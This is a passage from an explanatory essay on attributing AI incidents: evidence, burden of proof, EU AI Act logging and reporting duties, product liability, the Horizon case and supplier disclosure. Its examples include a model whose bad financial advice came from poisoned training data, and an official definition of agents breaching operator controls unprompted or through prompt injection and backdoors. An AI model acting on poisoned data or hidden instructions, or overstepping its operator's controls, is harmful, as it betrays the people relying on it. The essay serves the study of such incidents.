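These cases can't show how often organisations succeed at attribution, because the table omits compromises that nobody noticed. Suppose half of all compromises have obvious effects and half have subtle ones, and that organisations notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Nine out of ten known cases would then be obvious, and anyone who studied only those would think compromises were much easier to detect than they are. Organisations may also not disclose the compromises they notice unless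 they have a duty to report them. Wu's alleged changes went undetected for up to 21 months at a firm full of people who build and test models. A lender with no copy of its old parameters might never discover an edit that reversed a few loan decisions a week.

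## Who must prove what, and to whom

When xAI announced that nobody had approved the change to Grok's prompt, people outside the company had to take its word for it. Similarly, the lender's staff might know exactly which 3,000 people were wrongly refused because of the edit, but be unable to convince a regulator that the true number isn't 6,000.

An attribution is credible if someone with opposing interests can check it. Even a true attribution is not credible if the only evidence for it is the word of a company that benefits from it. To check an attribution, the other side needs the evidence, a method it can repeat, and a realistic chance of discovering a mistake.

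What the lender has to provide depends on who is checking:

- An applicant refused in week 22 wants to know whether the edit caused the refusal. The lender can hand over that person's record, prove that the record is in the log, and let an outside expert run the application through both files.
- A regulator may suspect the lender of undercounting. It needs all 60,000 records and the credit bureau's count to compare them with.
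- An employee accused of the edit wants to show that somebody else made it. The employee needs the access logs and a list of everyone who could have used the account.

### One incident, three investigations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can reach. In their example of the financial advice firm, three organisations investigate the same incident:

| | Supplier of the model | Firm that uses it | Regulator |
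|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box: weights, training data and the process that produced the model | Grey-box: logs, prompts, retrieval store and records of tool calls | Black-box: inputs, outputs and timing |
| What it preserves | Signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data | A frozen copy of the retrieval store, and timestamped logs | Transcripts and the version names the supplier reported |
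| What it finds | Poisoned training examples led to the bad advice | The suspect retrieval entry doesn't cause the advice by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | The harm was systematic, but the cause could be in the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The firm then files one incident report, rating its confidence in each claim separately. Its confidence is high for the poisoned training examples, medium for the route through its own system, and low for the behaviour seen from outside, because the supplier has since changed the model.

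These grades reflect how much each investigator could see, not how far anyone else should trust the result. The supplier's finding gets the highest grade, but neither the firm nor the regulator can check it. In this story the finding is easier to believe because the supplier blames its own training data, which could cost it money. If the supplier had blamed the firm's retrieval store, the firm would have wanted to see the tests.

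A supplier could mislead the firm with real test results. If it ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the firm was at fault, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one such result. The supplier could then report only that test. The firm therefore needs a list of every test, including those that found nothing.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their framework a first scaffold and acknowledge that it has not been evaluated on a body of real investigations. They assigned the three grades to an invented case, so nobody knows how often a "high confidence" finding would be wrong. They also warn that white-box techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently, so even full access may not justify high confidence. Real investigators may also have only partial access, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without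 the system prompt.

### Duties to log, report and disclose

Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and certain products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The earlier date would apply to the lender's scorecard, if something so simple counts as an AI system.

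Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The lender could therefore keep using an old scorecard for years without having any of these duties.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires developers to build high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for certain biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. One lender could log the hash of its parameter file with every decision while another logged only the score,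 and both could argue that they had complied.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act.

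Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* likewise refers financial institutions to their existing records. Deployers must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. The lender built the scorecard it uses, so it would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

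Article 73 comes closest in the Act to requiring the provider to establish a cause. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement of the law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

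During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who overwrote the lender's altered file to see whether approvals recovered could break this rule.

However, the edit might not count as a serious incident. The Act limits the term to deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wrongly refusing 3,000 loans would probably qualify only if the edit caused unlawful discrimination, for instance by ethnic origin.

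It is also unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. The 2026 regulation postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The bank's reading makes more practical sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The Commission was due to issue guidance for providers on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It had published only a draft, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, and the Latvian page still describes the guidance as a draft.

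Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The lender could accurately tell the applicant from week 22 that they scored 592 and needed 600, without revealing that the approved version would have given them 607.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the maker to present it in an understandable form.

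In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They include collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. None of these gives an injured outsider a right to the evidence. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

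| Rule | Applies from | Log | Explanation | Proven cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The system must be able to keep one | No | No |
| Article 18 | Same dates | No, but the provider keeps technical documents | No | No |
| Article 19 | Same dates | The provider keeps it | No | No |
| Article 26 | Same dates | The deployer keeps it | Only notice that the system is in use | No |
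| Article 73 | Disputed | No | A report to the authorities | No, a reasonable likelihood is enough |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Only what a court orders the maker to disclose | If a court requires one | Yes, unless a presumption applies |
| US agencies' practices | October 2026, voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | No |

Only the Product Liability Directive requires anyone to prove a cause, and it normally requires this of the injured person.

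### When the records are missing

In most civil cases, the person making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. Suppose the applicant refused in week 22 sues the lender, which has deleted the applications but knows the two versions' refusal rates. Those rates only show that the probability that the edit caused the refusal is between 6.5% and 100%, as calculated earlier. Neither side can show whether it is above or below 50%, so whichever has the burden of proof will lose.

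The burden also affects whether organisations keep records in the first place. Imagine a law that awards $1,000 to everyone the edit wrongly refused, and suppose all 27,600 people refused in those six weeks make a claim:

| Who has the burden of proof? | Lender pays if it has full records | Lender pays if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants | $3 million | Nothing |
| The lender | $3 million | $27.6 million |

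If the applicants have the burden of proof, the lender saves $3 million by having no records. If the lender has it, missing records cost it an extra $24.6 million, which is a strong reason to keep them. But that money would go to 24,600 people whom the approved version would also have refused. A court could instead order the lender to pay everyone in proportion to the probability that the edit had harmed them, about $109 each. The lender would then pay the right total, but each person the edit had harmed would get only about a ninth of their loss.

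The Product Liability Directive shifts part of the burden of proof to the maker. If the maker doesn't disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

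In the case of the hypothetical hospital whose AI system gives fatal advice on surgery, the patients' families benefit from the first presumption if the software's maker has logs and refuses to produce them. That presumption doesn't help them if the maker never kept logs, because it has nothing to withhold. The directive's preamble treats a missing logging function as a reason to presume a defect, but only if the law required the product to have one. Article 12 won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so families harmed in 2027 would have to find that requirement in another law.

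The directive wouldn't help the lender's applicants or the advice firm's clients, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, but decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts can also presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A lender that lost its logs through carelessness would avoid this presumption, although the court could still order other measures to make up for the loss.

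### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours whoever relies on it. Until 2000, a 1984 law required anyone using computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms. The Commission thought it served little purpose, since most computer errors were either easy to spot or came from mistakes in the data people had entered. The errors caused by the lender's altered file were of neither kind, because every score looked plausible and the applicants' data were correct.

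The best-known failures involved Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. From 1999 to 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors secured convictions against more than 900 people who ran or worked in its branches, after Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable unless the defence gave the court reason to doubt it. But Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of Horizon's errors, and the defendants usually had only their own testimony.

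Branch managers could face a similar burden in civil cases. In 2007 a court held that Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, so he had to pay about £26,000, plus £321,000 in legal costs.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change those accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

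The presumption was only partly to blame. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it should have. If it had done so, defendants could have used its records to rebut the presumption. Removing the presumption would also burden trials, which constantly rely on phone records, messages and card payments that nobody seriously doubts.

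Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a middle option to the Ministry of Justice in 2020. The party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known errors, changes and security audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the problems hadn't affected the evidence. From January to April 2025, the ministry held a call for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly, as it applies in criminal cases.

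The presumption could also affect an employee charged in England with editing the lender's file. The court would presume that the access log was correct, and the employee would need a reason to doubt it. The lender might be the only party that knew whether its logging software had ever recorded the wrong account.

The presumption would be true of the lender's scoring software, which applied the altered file correctly, but it wouldn't show that anyone had authorised the numbers in the file.

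### Should suppliers have to disclose their evidence?

As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, investigators have no standard way to obtain evidence from a model's supplier. The advice firm's clients have even less evidence than the regulator, since they may have only their own conversations with the assistant, and they can't find poisoned training examples in those. Disclosure could also help the supplier's other customers, whose systems may have the same fault.

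Suppliers object that their weights and training methods are valuable secrets, and that a rival could bring a weak claim just to see them. Courts already have ways to protect such secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Product Liability Directive also lets courts protect trade secrets during a case.

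Privacy is harder to protect, because training data and logs contain information about people not involved in the dispute. The advice firm's clients need to see only the poisoned examples, but someone has to search the whole collection to find them. The supplier could run the search while an independent expert watched.

Disclosure also creates security risks. A copy of the weights could leak, and a detailed account of the poisoning could help the next attacker. An expert could work on the supplier's own machines and delay publishing the details until the supplier had fixed the fault. These precautions reduce the risk, but one more person with access may still matter if the model has dangerous capabilities.

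These objections are good reasons to restrict who sees the evidence, but they don't justify leaving the supplier as the only judge of its own model. The strongest practical objection to relying on experts is their cost. If a full examination cost $500,000, nobody would pay for one to recover $1,000. The cost would be about $167 each if it were split among the lender's 3,000 wrongly refused applicants, so a regulator or a group claim is more realistic than thousands of separate cases.

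Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, can request documents through the authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. When the EU's AI Office investigates a company, the company can see the case file, subject to the protection of business secrets, and the Office must publish the main content of its decision. These provisions don't give the injured person access to the file or the model, but the published decision could support their claim.

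A duty to disclose also has to come with a duty to keep records. Otherwise a supplier could protect itself by recording less.

### Calling a fault an attack, or an attack a fault

Even an organisation that discloses its evidence may have reasons to favour one explanation of the cause. The lender can present itself as a victim by blaming an attacker, and its insurance may cover sabotage but not its own mistakes. Blaming someone else doesn't always reduce its liability, though. The SEC's findings against Two Sigma concerned the firm's weak controls, even though an employee had allegedly made the changes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker whose defective product let an attacker in remains fully liable to the injured person.

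The lender might instead prefer to call the edit a configuration error, which could help it avoid a police investigation, alarmed customers and awkward questions about what else the insider had reached. If its staff believed this, they might restore the approved file and never check the other systems the same account could change.

Official definitions can add to these incentives. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. They don't treat actions resulting from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as the primary cause of such an incident. If an agent made an unauthorised payment, its developer might therefore prefer to blame a hidden instruction, because otherwise the agent acted unprompted. Investigators have to establish what caused the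 agent's actions before they can classify the incident.

An organisation's announcement that it suffered an attack is weak evidence if the organisation would probably have said the same after an ordinary fault. We assumed earlier that one in 20 unexplained changes is an attack. If organisations blame an attacker after 90% of attacks and 60% of faults, the announcement raises the probability of an attack only from 5% to 7%. If they are reluctant to admit attacks, and report one after 60% of attacks but only 1% of faults, it raises the probability to 76%. Outsiders rarely know whether an organisation has more incentive to blame an attacker or to hide an attack, so they need to see the change requests and access logs behind the announcement.
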